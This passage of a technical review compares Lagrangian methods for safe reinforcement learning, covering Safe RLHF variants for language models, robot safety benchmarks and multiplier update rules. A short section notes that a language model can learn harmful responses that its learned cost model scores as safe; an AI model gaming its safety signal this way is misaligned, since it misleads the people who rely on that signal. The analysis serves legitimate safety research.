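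In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded its cost limit. In a single trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. However, both methods used a cost model trained without the safety-label terms, so its zero point is arbitrary, and meeting a limit of zero in these trials doesn't imply that people would judge the average response safe.

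*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare harms more directly. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the trained model and the starting model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It averages the improvements across all ranks, counting any worsening as zero, and uses a multiplier to keep the average above a set amount, here 10. If 95 percent of the ranks improve by 12, the average is 11.4 and the constraint holds, no matter how much worse the other 5 percent become. The unweighted version can therefore still allow rare severe harms. Other versions give more weight to the highest costs, and one counts only those.

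The cost model scored 93 percent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Five of the seven RAD versions scored higher, up to 97 percent for the one that counts only the highest costs, and two scored lower, at 92 and 88 percent. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated the responses of one tail-weighted version above Safe RLHF's in 28.0 percent of cases and below them in 19.9 percent. The unweighted version roughly tied with Safe RLHF. This pattern fits the weakness in the unweighted constraint, but the gains are modest. The version with 97 percent safe responses also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

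### When the cost model is wrong

In the robot experiments, measured costs could correct a bad cost critic, but Safe RLHF lacks this check because its costs come from a learned model. If the language model learns to give harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, λ still falls. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same problem with learned rewards, and notes that models trained without a drift penalty often write nonsense. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists separate reward and cost constraints as a remedy, but separating them can't help when the cost model is wrong.

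Dai and colleagues' defenses were the drift penalty, new labels in every round and human evaluation. New labels matter because the cost model for the third round classified only 85.9 percent of test responses correctly. Later users often skip the relabeling and train against fixed, released models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, fine-tunes the small language model Pythia-70m against the "unified" reward and cost models, which Dai and colleagues built for evaluation and kept out of training.

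Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, it labels advice to call a locksmith unsafe. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model accepted 94 as safe. Human reviewers confirmed at least 714 as safe, so the cost model had wrongly rejected more than 600. These figures are hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that a released Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.6 percent of such responses. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests the two studies also used different thresholds or even different signs for the score.

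Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They reason that five responses to one prompt form ten pairs but have only five safety labels, so the comparisons should outweigh the labels and push the costs of some safe responses above zero. This seems wrong for the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which applies both responses' safety labels again in every pair. When a safe response's cost reaches zero, its label pushes the cost down harder than a comparison with a safer response pushes it up. The argument does apply to cost models trained on comparisons alone, as in HC-RLHF.

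CS-RLHF replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labeled examples, and the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, much like P3O on legged robots. In 1,172 comparisons, people found CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. On 120 attack prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF 22, but CS-RLHF's own cost model rated the responses. Because CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, the results don't show that a fixed penalty is better than a learned multiplier. Dai and colleagues had found that a plain classifier gave a worse cost signal than their combined model, so the quality of the labeled examples may matter more than the type of model.

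### What has replaced PPO, and sometimes the multiplier

Some successors keep the original update. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses it with a later dataset, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that take images and text. HC-RLHF and RAD keep the multiplier but drop PPO and its critics, and instead generate two responses to each prompt and use one response's score as the baseline for the other.

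GRPO, another algorithm without a critic, compares each response's score with those of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that combining reward and cost before this division distorts the effect of the multipliers. If reward and cost each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, then at λ = 3 their combination has a standard deviation of 3.16, and the division cuts the weight on reward from 1 to 0.32. With several constraints, raising one multiplier also weakens the effect of the others. Standardizing reward and each cost separately before combining them avoids this, and the multipliers were more stable in practice. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) likewise computes a separate advantage for each objective before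 applying the multipliers.

Swings in λ are a particular problem for language models because developers release the final model, not an average over training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates so that the final model converges, not only the average.

Other methods avoid reinforcement learning by training directly on preference pairs. *BSO* (2026) describes two such methods. CAN calculates the best λ before training, while SafeDPO has no multiplier and reverses any preference for an unsafe response over a safe one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

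*CAPO* (2026) provides the most recent evidence for adapting the multiplier. It rewrites the instructions given to language-model agents and adjusts one multiplier per constraint based on measured violations. Fixed penalties failed to keep agents within their limits across domains, whether used to choose instructions or to train agents with GRPO, while CAPO's adaptive multipliers brought them within the limits. CAPO does not change the model's weights, so its advantage over the GRPO agents could come from rewriting instructions as well as from the multipliers.

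## Benchmark suites and large comparisons, since 2022

The 2019 Safety Gym experiments tested three constrained algorithms at a single cost limit. Since 2022, researchers have released larger suites with more robots, more algorithms and other cost limits. The Lagrangian methods still usually incur less cost than CPO. Their rank against other algorithms depends on how each team tuned them, which code library it used and which limit it chose.

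### Sixteen tasks, tuned one at a time

Safety Gym ran on MuJoCo, which was proprietary at the time. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) uses the free PyBullet engine instead. It has four robots (a ball, a car, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged ant) and four tasks for each, making 16 combinations. Circle and Gather come from the 2017 CPO paper. In Reach the robot visits a series of goals among obstacles, and in Run it races down a corridor without crossing the edges or exceeding a speed limit.

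For every task, Gronauer tried nine settings of each constrained algorithm, with four seeds per setting, and reported the highest return among the settings that met the limit. Gronauer used the same runs to choose the setting and to score it, so the scores are somewhat inflated, but this applies to every algorithm. Gronauer scored only the finished policy, tested without random exploration, so violations during training don't affect the score. This is reasonable for a policy that learns in simulation and then moves to a robot.

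TRPO-Lagrangian came first on 10 of the 16 tasks, including two ties at the printed precision. It was weaker on Gather, where rewards and costs are rare, and exceeded the limit on two of the four Gather tasks. The older primal-dual method from 2017, which also has a learned multiplier, ended at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three of the four Run tasks, where cost rises within a few updates. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on only one of them, by 60 percent.

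The two methods differ mainly in that TRPO-Lagrangian has a line search and updates λ by plain gradient descent, while the older method has no line search and uses Adam. Gronauer found that Adam made TRPO-Lagrangian's cost swing more, as expected from Adam's delayed response to a falling cost. But the older method had fewer violations with Adam than without it, so the best optimizer for λ seems to depend on the rest of the algorithm.

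CPO did much better here than in Safety Gym. It exceeded the limit on three of the 16 tasks, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian, and never by more than 21 percent. Gronauer attributes the improvement to exploration noise, which shrank steadily to zero in these runs but stayed constant in Ray and colleagues' runs. This competes with the explanation that CPO failed in 2019 because of approximation errors, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the tasks and tuning also changed. CPO's better compliance came with lower returns on the Circle tasks, where it earned 33 to 72 percent of unconstrained TRPO's return, compared with 74 to 96 percent for TRPO-Lagrangian.

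No algorithm had a single setting that worked on every task. Gronauer therefore recommends comparing algorithms over a grid of settings, but few later benchmarks have done so.

### GUARD and a limit of zero

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) added robot arms, more walking robots and "ghosts", which are hazards that drift toward the robot. They tested TRPO and seven constrained algorithms built on it, on 45 tasks with two seeds each. Like Ray and colleagues, they report return, episodic cost and cost rate, but they use a different cost limit, zero, for every constrained algorithm.

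Almost no result reached zero cost, so ranking feasible policies above infeasible ones can't order the algorithms. A reader has to weigh return against cost instead. The table shows two tasks in which a robot moves to goals among eight ghosts. Each cell gives the return and then the cost per episode.

| Algorithm | Point robot | Three-joint arm |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 26.0, 6.8 | 94.7, 35.7 |
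| TRPO-Lagrangian | 26.3, 2.1 | 15.5, 7.5 |
| TRPO-FAC | 25.9, 2.6 | 38.0, 7.0 |
| CPO | 26.5, 2.6 | 114.9, 15.2 |
| PCPO | 26.0, 3.9 | 126.4, 10.2 |

On the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian matched CPO's return at a slightly lower cost. On the arm, it incurred half of CPO's cost but earned less than a seventh of the return. Which policy is better on the arm depends on the cost limit. At a limit of 10, only TRPO-Lagrangian's policy would be feasible. At a limit of 20, both would be, and CPO's would be far better.

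The cost limit of zero probably hurt TRPO-Lagrangian on the arm, because λ could only rise. Training ran for 200 rounds with a multiplier learning rate of 0.005, and the product of the two is 1. If λ starts at zero and is updated once per round by the plain rule, it ends at the run's average episodic cost. That is about 3.4 for the point robot and 5.8 for the arm, which would give cost 77 and 85 percent of the weight, respectively.

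TRPO-FAC learns a separate multiplier for each state, as Bohez and colleagues had done on their real robot arm. It earned more than twice the reward of TRPO-Lagrangian at a slightly lower cost, which suggests that using a single multiplier for all states was part of the difficulty. These arm scores are uncertain, though, because CPO and PCPO both earned more reward than unconstrained TRPO, and two seeds are too few to tell whether that was chance.

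The arm is an extreme case of a pattern seen across the 45 tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on 39 of them, and CPO had a higher return on 43. In some tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian barely accomplished the goal. In Defense, where the robot must keep intruders out of a circle, the point robot scored −12 with TRPO-Lagrangian, 37 with CPO and 72 with TRPO. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that Lagrangian methods favor safety at the expense of reward when necessary, particularly on robots with many joints, and they note that Ray and colleagues had seen the same on Doggo.

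### Safety-Gymnasium and its two libraries

Safety Gym depended on a software package that lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it as *Safety-Gymnasium* on the current version of MuJoCo and added two robots, speed-limit tasks, realistic camera images, teams of agents and pairs of robot hands. They released it with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. OmniSafe, a library from many of the same developers that was published in a journal in 2024, uses the same tasks. Most later comparisons of Lagrangian methods use SafePO or OmniSafe.

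Both libraries publish scores at a cost limit of 25. The table counts the tasks on which each algorithm's average cost was within that limit. SafePO's 26 tasks include 20 navigation tasks, all at the first difficulty level. OmniSafe's 14 include eight navigation tasks, half of them at the harder second level.

| Algorithm | SafePO, of 26 | OmniSafe, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19 | 8 |
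| PPO with a PID multiplier | 15 | 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 7 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | – | 10 |
| RCPO | 13 | 8 |
| CPO | 14 | 6 |
| PCPO | 15 | 7 |
| CUP | 17 | 7 |
| FOCOPS | 12 | 6 |

In SafePO, PPO-Lagrangian has the best record of meeting the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian shares last place. As in 2019, TRPO-Lagrangian compensates with higher returns, earning more than PPO-Lagrangian on 15 of the 26 tasks and less on ten. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all four Doggo tasks, but on three of them it earned less than a tenth of PPO's return.

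The evidence on PID multipliers is mixed. Ji and colleagues found that the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian spent less of its training far above the limit, with similar returns, but its final policies met the limit on fewer tasks than plain PPO-Lagrangian's. In OmniSafe, adding a PID multiplier did not change the number of tasks on which PPO met the limit, but it raised TRPO's number from seven to ten.

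Two early-termination algorithms, one built on PPO and one on TRPO, have the best record in OmniSafe, meeting the cost limit on all 14 tasks without a Lagrange multiplier. They end an episode when its cost reaches the limit, and on several tasks their average cost is exactly 25.00. On the first-level button task with the point robot, the PPO version had a return of 7.5, compared with 4.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, and the TRPO version had 9.5, compared with 6.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Early termination suits robots that can safely stop at any moment, which excludes walking robots and drones in flight.

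### The same algorithm in different code

Ji and colleagues also ran the same algorithms from several libraries on the same ten tasks. They summarize each implementation by dividing its average return, as a fraction of PPO's, by its average cost, as a multiple of the limit. PPO-Lagrangian in SafePO averaged 0.44 of PPO's return at 0.69 of the cost limit, for a ratio of 0.64. The table also gives the number of tasks on which each implementation's cost was within the limit.

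| Algorithm | SafePO | OpenAI's 2019 code | Gronauer's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 (7 tasks) | 0.41 (8 tasks) | – |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 (5 tasks) | 0.40 (7 tasks) | 0.46 (8 tasks) |
| CPO | 0.56 (6 tasks) | 0.27 (3 tasks) | 0.17 (5 tasks) |

PPO-Lagrangian's ratio is more than 50 percent higher in SafePO than in OpenAI's code. Within SafePO, the ratios of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian differ by only about a quarter. Researchers who ran a new algorithm in SafePO but copied the PPO-Lagrangian score from a paper that used OpenAI's code could therefore report a 50 percent improvement even if the new algorithm were no better than PPO-Lagrangian.

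The order of the algorithms also changes between libraries. CPO is ahead of TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO but well behind it in the other two. PPO-Lagrangian clearly leads TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO, while the two are practically tied in OpenAI's code. Any ranking of these algorithms therefore applies only to particular implementations with particular settings.

The ratio is also a questionable measure, because it rewards cutting cost below the limit and has no special penalty for exceeding it. TRPO-Lagrangian has its highest ratio in SafePO, where it met the limit on the fewest tasks. Safety Gym's ranking rule would probably place that version last of the three.

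The humanoid robot accounts for much of SafePO's lead over the 2019 code. On that robot, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian earned 72 percent of PPO's return and the older version earned only 7 percent, so it had apparently not learned to walk. The code differences described earlier, such as whether a library normalizes observations, could produce such a gap. Ji and colleagues developed SafePO, so they may also have had better settings for it than for the other two.

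### Tracing the return-cost frontier

A benchmark with one cost limit per task shows only one point on the trade-off curve between return and cost. In a 2025 paper revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues measured the whole curve for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four of them navigation tasks with the point robot and four speed-limit tasks. The main experiments all used PPO in OmniSafe, with ten seeds and 35 million steps per run.

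The first part of the experiment fixed the multiplier λ at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, each about 21 percent larger than the one before. The average return and average cost at each value together trace the return-cost frontier. The second part trained three methods at two limits per task: the gradient update (the usual multiplier step), a PID update, and a fixed multiplier chosen from the frontier for that limit. The whole experiment took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

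The slope of the frontier shows how much return a designer gives up by tightening the limit. Spoor and colleagues describe three shapes. On Circle, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so tightening the limit to 25 sacrifices little return, but tightening it to 10 sacrifices more. On Button, it is almost straight. On Hopper, it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

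The same limit can therefore be lenient on one task and severe on another. On Button, PPO with a low fixed weight on cost reached a return close to 30, but at a limit of 25 none of the three methods had a return above 5.6. Benchmarks that set the limit to 25 on every task therefore compare algorithms on Button after all of them have lost most of their return, and small differences in return determine the ranking.

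At a limit of 25, the suitable Lagrange multiplier ranged from 0.73 on the Push task to 4.33 on Button, and was 2.31 on Goal. Lowering the limit to 10 raised the multiplier for Goal to 4.67.

Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, as Stooke and colleagues had proposed, so λ sets the ratio between the two gradients rather than a fixed weight on cost. With exact gradients, the two could cancel only at λ = 1, and any other value would move training toward maximizing reward alone or minimizing cost alone. Real gradient estimates are very noisy, and the noise adds to their measured size, which is probably why the sweep found intermediate policies. The frontier shows what this procedure reached in 35 million steps, and better policies may exist.

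The curves are also smoothed averages, so a multiplier read from them can produce a cost that misses the limit. On Button, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 14.1, a gap that Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing. On Hopper, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 400 was 0.07, lower than any value in the sweep, and it gave a cost of 429.

The frontier depends on the algorithm as well as the task. In a smaller test on Circle, with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds, PPO-Lagrangian had a better trade-off than SAC-Lagrangian. OmniSafe's off-policy scores had favored SAC-Lagrangian on the goal task, so neither result shows which algorithm is better in general.

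### Two update rules at two limits

The goal task shows how much the choice of limit matters. Each cell gives the return and then the cost.

| Method | Limit 10 | Limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier from the frontier | 5.8, 8.5 | 23.8, 25.5 |
| Gradient update | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.8, 25.5 |
| PID update | 22.3, 27.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |

With gradient updates, PPO-Lagrangian returned 6.6 at a cost limit of 10 and 22.8 at a limit of 25, an average gain of about one point of return per unit of allowed cost. The code and settings were the same, so without the limits, the two returns could be mistaken for those of a poor algorithm and a good one.

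The PID update shows the opposite danger at a limit of 10. Its return was more than three times that of the gradient update, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 barely changed its behavior.

No method was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. Among the methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven combinations, the PID update in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit in the remaining combination, the goal task with a limit of 25. On Button and Push, the best method changed with the limit, from the gradient update at 10 to the PID update at 25.

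The gradient update met limits most reliably, doing so in 12 of the 16 combinations, compared with nine for each of the others. Its four misses were all by less than 3. The fixed multiplier was less reliable even though it drew on 250 earlier runs on the same task.

Many of the wins could be due to chance. On Button at a limit of 25, the PID update won because its average cost of 24.9 was under the limit, while the gradient update averaged 26.7. The PID costs had a standard deviation of 8.4 over ten runs, so the standard error of their average is about 2.7, and repeating the experiment could easily reverse the result. The goal task has no winner at 25 only because two of the methods exceeded the limit by half a unit.

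A method can also meet the cost limit without making good use of the cost it allows. On Hopper, gradient updates returned 1,683 at limits of both 25 and 400. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier returned 4,089 at a cost of 284, while the gradient update returned only 2,940 at a cost of 315. The standard deviation of the fixed multiplier's cost was 428, however, so some of its runs went far over the limit even though the average was below it.

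### A PID update with very small gains

The study tested the PID update with only one setting, in which K_P and K_I were both 0.0001 and K_D was zero. The plain gradient rule had a step size of 0.035. Since K_I plays the same role as that step size, the PID version adjusted λ 350 times more slowly. If OmniSafe applied Adam to the gradient rule, the difference was about 20-fold at a violation of 17.5.

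A short calculation suggests that training ended before the PID update could raise λ far enough. At 20,000 steps per round, 35 million steps allow 1,750 updates. On the goal task with a limit of 10, the final cost was 17.5 over the limit. That violation adds 0.00175 to λ per update, or about 3.1 over the whole run. Starting from 1, λ would reach about 4.1, below the 4.67 needed according to the frontier. With a limit of 25, λ would reach 2.0, below the 2.31 needed. The real values would be somewhat higher because early policies had higher costs, but the cost was still above the limit at the end, so λ was still rising.

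Results on the other tasks fit this explanation. In five combinations the frontier indicated a multiplier above 2, and the PID update exceeded the limit in four of them. Most of its wins came where the right multiplier was close to the starting value of λ = 1.

The other two terms had almost no effect. K_D was zero, and with K_P at 0.0001 a violation of 17.5 changes λ by only 0.00175. FSRL's default K_P is 500 times larger. Spoor and colleagues describe this setting as the most common one in practice and say a wider search would be useful.

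The results therefore don't contradict Stooke and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that PID control performed better and was less sensitive to settings. The results show that a slow multiplier can fail to reach a tight limit even in 35 million steps. A fair test would give both rules the same number of tuning runs, as Gronauer did for other algorithms, and then compare them at several limits.

### Choosing limits for the next benchmarks

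Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at two or three limits per task, including at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 15 and 40 for the goal task, 50 and 150 for Button, and 5 and 400 for most of the speed-limit tasks. They do not recommend the usual limit of 25 for any of the eight tasks. Their comparison used only some of the recommended values, so nobody yet knows how the update rules rank at the others.

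They also encourage the designers of other benchmarks, such as HASARD and SafeOR-Gym, to publish frontiers. Both suites date from 2025. HASARD is for agents that learn from vision, and SafeOR-Gym contains practical problems from operations research. A frontier would be particularly useful in operations research, where a company can often say what an extra unit of cost is worth.

*CRAX*, a fast benchmark from June 2026, still uses a single limit, counting a policy as safe if its cost is below 25. It has eight environments at three difficulty levels. In each environment, the safe algorithm with the highest reward wins. The main baselines are all on-policy and most build on PPO, so they differ mainly in how they handle the constraint. In a separate test, SAC-Lagrangian matched its on-policy counterpart's performance but ran at about a third of the speed. With ten seeds and 500 million steps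 per run, the averages should be steadier than those of earlier suites, although a different limit could still change which algorithm wins.

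## How often the Lagrangian baselines are strong or weak

Papers that propose a new constrained algorithm usually compare it with at least one learned-multiplier method, most often PPO-Lagrangian. A baseline is strong if it is feasible and its return is within, say, 10 percent of the best feasible return. It is weak if it violates the constraint or its return falls much further below the best.

### Eleven comparisons from 2024 to 2026

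The table below covers eleven papers that compared PPO-, TRPO-, SAC- or TD3-Lagrangian with other constrained methods and reported a clear result. They are a convenience sample, so the counts can suggest a pattern but not establish the true rate.

Six of the papers are new in this section. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) is a benchmark of practical problems from operations research. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proposes a method whose final policy provably converges in simple settings. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adjusts the reward and cost gradients when they conflict. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster multiplier update. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*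 (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy built on a diffusion model. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner for air strikes in a wargame simulator.

| Comparison | Baseline | Set-up | Result for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeOR-Gym* | TRPO-Lagrangian | Operations research problems | Strong: best overall |
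| *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* | PPO-Lagrangian | Limit 25, 10 million steps, 5 seeds; OmniSafe, tuned by grid search | Strong: best on two of three tasks |
| *CRAX* | PPO-Lagrangian | Limit 25, 500 million steps, 10 seeds; tuning sweeps | Strong on cost: met every limit on the two harder levels |
| Keswani and colleagues | SAC-Lagrangian | Limit 25, 5 seeds | Mixed: near the best return on HalfCheetah, 55% of it on Ant |
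| Liu and colleagues | SAC- and TD3-Lagrangian | Limit 25, 1 to 3 million steps; OmniSafe | Mixed: feasible on four and five of eight tasks |
| Latyshev and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian | Limits 25 and 2, 5 million steps | Weak: far behind on return |
| *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | PPO-Lagrangian | Speed-limit tasks; benchmark developers' settings, then a new learning rate | Weak on return and safety |
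| Wagner and colleagues | PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian | Limit 0, 20 million steps, 5 seeds; SafePO defaults | Weak on most of seven tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO-, TRPO-, TD3- and DDPG-Lagrangian | Limit 25, 5 seeds; OmniSafe defaults | Weak, when scored over training |
| Cheng and colleagues | SAC- and PPO-Lagrangian | Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks, 10 seeds | Weak: costs too high on several tasks |
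| Bagci and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian | 5% of missions, 8,000 training missions, 3 seeds | Weak: above 5% in at least one test |

The Lagrangian baseline is strong in three comparisons, mixed in two and weak in six. Three of the papers show in more detail how such results arise.

### SB-TRPO and a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues gave all ten of their baselines a cost limit of zero because they wanted policies that never touch a hazard. Their own method, SB-TRPO, has no Lagrange multiplier. At each update, it computes one trust-region step that raises return as fast as possible and another that lowers cost as fast as possible, then mixes the two. The mix must achieve at least 75 percent of the predicted cost reduction that the cost step would achieve alone.

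Each cell below gives the average return, counting any episode that incurred a cost as zero, followed by the share of episodes with no cost.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Circle | 7.5, 99% | 7.5, 86% | 11, 81% |
| Point, Push | 0.33, 79% | −0.29, 59% | −0.49, 78% |
| Car, Push | 0.38, 71% | −0.13, 65% | −0.19, 89% |
| Point, Goal | 1.6, 68% | 1.3, 47% | 0.09, 79% |
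| Car, Goal | 1.4, 66% | 1.2, 45% | 0.23, 75% |
| Hopper | 860, 100% | 510, 58% | 72, 60% |
| Swimmer | 48, 98% | 18, 57% | 1.3, 33% |

TRPO-Lagrangian did well on Circle. On the push and goal tasks it was fairly safe but achieved almost nothing, and on Hopper and Swimmer it was neither safe nor productive. PPO-Lagrangian came close to SB-TRPO's return on the goal tasks, but more than half of its episodes there were unsafe.

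Wagner and colleagues blame the multiplier, which can't fall when the cost limit is zero. This may explain TRPO-Lagrangian's low returns, but it doesn't explain PPO-Lagrangian's high costs. With SafePO's defaults, λ starts at 0.001 and can rise by about 0.035 at each of 1,000 updates, so it should have ended near 35, which is hardly too lenient a penalty. PPO-Lagrangian still had an average cost of 54 on the car's goal task. Sparse costs and noisy gradients seem a more likely cause, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that these limit every method on the harder tasks.

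Wagner and colleagues also reran four baselines with a cost limit of 15 instead of zero, and the results depended on the task. On the point robot's push task, the reward of SafePO's RCPO, a close relative of TRPO-Lagrangian, rose from −0.48 to 0.43, above SB-TRPO's 0.33, but its share of safe episodes fell from 84 to 60 percent. On the point robot's goal task, its reward rose from about zero to 1.0, with 71 percent of episodes safe. On Swimmer, however, it incurred some cost in every episode. Wagner and colleagues conclude that a positive limit is the wrong target when any violation is a catastrophe. That is reasonable, but the zero limit also explains much of the baselines' poor performance on the navigation tasks.

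SB-TRPO was tuned slightly more than the baselines, which kept their default settings. Its 75 percent setting came from a light search between 60 and 90 percent. The extra tuning probably mattered little, since other values in that range only traded some return for safety.

### ADRC-Lagrangian and its 74 percent

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the swings in λ. Their method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from engineering, to extend the PID Lagrangian in two ways. First, the target for cost starts at the policy's current cost and falls gradually to the limit. If the cost starts at 65 and the limit is 25, the target with a typical setting is about 54 after ten time units and 33 after thirty. Second, an "observer" estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and from the changing policy, and corrects λ accordingly. The observer's gain adapts during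 training, so users have less to tune.

The experiments covered 12 navigation tasks and four base algorithms. ADRC had the lowest rate of training violations in 37 of the 48 combinations. This included 23 of the 24 combinations with PPO and TRPO, but only 14 of the 24 with DDPG and TD3. On the racecar's button task, for instance, TD3 exceeded the limit in 72 percent of training episodes with a plain multiplier and 84 percent with ADRC.

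The paper's abstract reports violations up to 74 percent less frequent and 89 percent smaller, and average costs up to 67 percent lower. All three figures match a single comparison, PPO on the racecar's goal task, in which ADRC exceeded the limit in 20.4 percent of training episodes and the PID Lagrangian in 79.3 percent. But the ADRC run came from a sensitivity test in which one gain was a tenth of its default, while the PID baseline kept its default settings. With default settings for both, and five seeds, the rates were 47.1 and 72.3 percent, a reduction of 35 percent, about half the 74 percent in the abstract. One appendix table lists the 20.4 percent under TRPO on a different task, which looks like a copying error.

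The measure also favors cautious policies, because it counts every episode whose cost exceeds 25, although the constraint applies only to the average. A policy with an average cost of exactly 25 could exceed the limit in about half of its episodes. On Hopper, TRPO with a PID multiplier had an average training cost of 24.4, within the limit, but 39 percent of its episodes were above 25. ADRC reduced that to 0.9 percent, with an average cost of 12.0, but its average training return was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. A PID multiplier with a limit of 12 might have achieved much the same. Without that run, it is hard to tell whether ADRC had fewer violations because it controlled λ better or simply because it kept the average cost further below the limit.

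### A tuned PPO-Lagrangian against newer methods

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* adds a squared penalty to the objective, much as LAMBDA does, and makes ten policy updates between changes of λ. The paper tests this method with PPO and with SPMA, a newer policy update, on three speed-limit tasks. Each cell gives the final return, followed by how far the average cost was above or below the limit of 25.

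| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Augmented, PPO | Augmented, SPMA | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3224, −5.0 | 3043, +2.4 | 3202, −2.7 | 3011, −11.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 3010, −7.7 | 2934, −7.1 | 2933, −0.7 | 2686, +6.2 |
| Hopper | 1675, −6.6 | 1644, −9.9 | 1687, −6.1 | 1683, +3.9 |

PPO-Lagrangian was feasible on all three tasks, with the highest return on Ant and HalfCheetah and a return within 1 percent of the best on Hopper. Its lead on Ant is too small to mean much with five seeds, so it is safest to call that result a tie. The paper describes its own methods as comparable to the baselines and argues for them mainly on theoretical grounds. It also says the SPMA version satisfied the constraints most consistently, but PPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost on every task and a lower worst-case cost on two of the three.

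The PPO-Lagrangian baseline was tuned unusually carefully. Its listed search covers two batch sizes, three clipping ranges, three policy learning rates and four multiplier learning rates, or 72 combinations. The augmented methods had larger grids, of 216 and 504 combinations. CPO had only one setting, so its scores are weak evidence of what it can do. The searches were probably partial, since the reported 800 processor-hours were enough for only about 200 runs. The experimenters also removed OmniSafe's division by 1 + λ from the baselines, and PPO-Lagrangian did well without it.

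On HalfCheetah and Hopper, this PPO-Lagrangian also scored higher than every final policy in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison with other safe-learning methods, where the best returns were 2,469 and 1,555 respectively. This suggests that library defaults produce much lower returns than the algorithm can achieve, but the evidence is weak because the training lengths may differ. All three tasks are speed-limit tasks, where multipliers have generally done well, so the result may not carry over to crowded navigation.

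### One set of runs, two winners

The HalfCheetah results in the ADRC study depend heavily on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues trained seven algorithms with three seeds each and published one table for training and another for the final policies. The four algorithms below include PDO, an early learned-multiplier method.

| Algorithm | Training episodes over the limit | Final return | Final cost |
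|---|---|---|---|
| PDO | 32.0% | 2469 | 5.8 |
| RCPO | 18.3% | 2297 | 15.0 |
| TRPO with ADRC | 1.2% | 2394 | 14.6 |
| RCPO with ADRC | 0.0% | 1642 | 10.2 |

RCPO with ADRC has the fewest violations during training of all seven algorithms, and PDO has the most. The two swap places when the algorithms are ranked by final return within the limit of 25. PDO also has the lowest final cost. An engineer who trains in simulation and deploys the result would choose PDO, while one who trains on the real machine would choose one of the ADRC versions. TRPO with ADRC ranks second on both measures and seems the best compromise. Three seeds are too few to distinguish its final return from PDO's, given standard deviations of 400 to 600 points.

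A single table can thus support either "the old method is unsafe" or "the old method is best", and both are true.

### Why rankings differ

PPO-Lagrangian learns slowly, so its results depend on the step budget. It was weak after five million steps in Latyshev and colleagues' experiments but reliable after 500 million in *CRAX*. Cheng and colleagues also stressed that their off-policy method needed far fewer environment steps.

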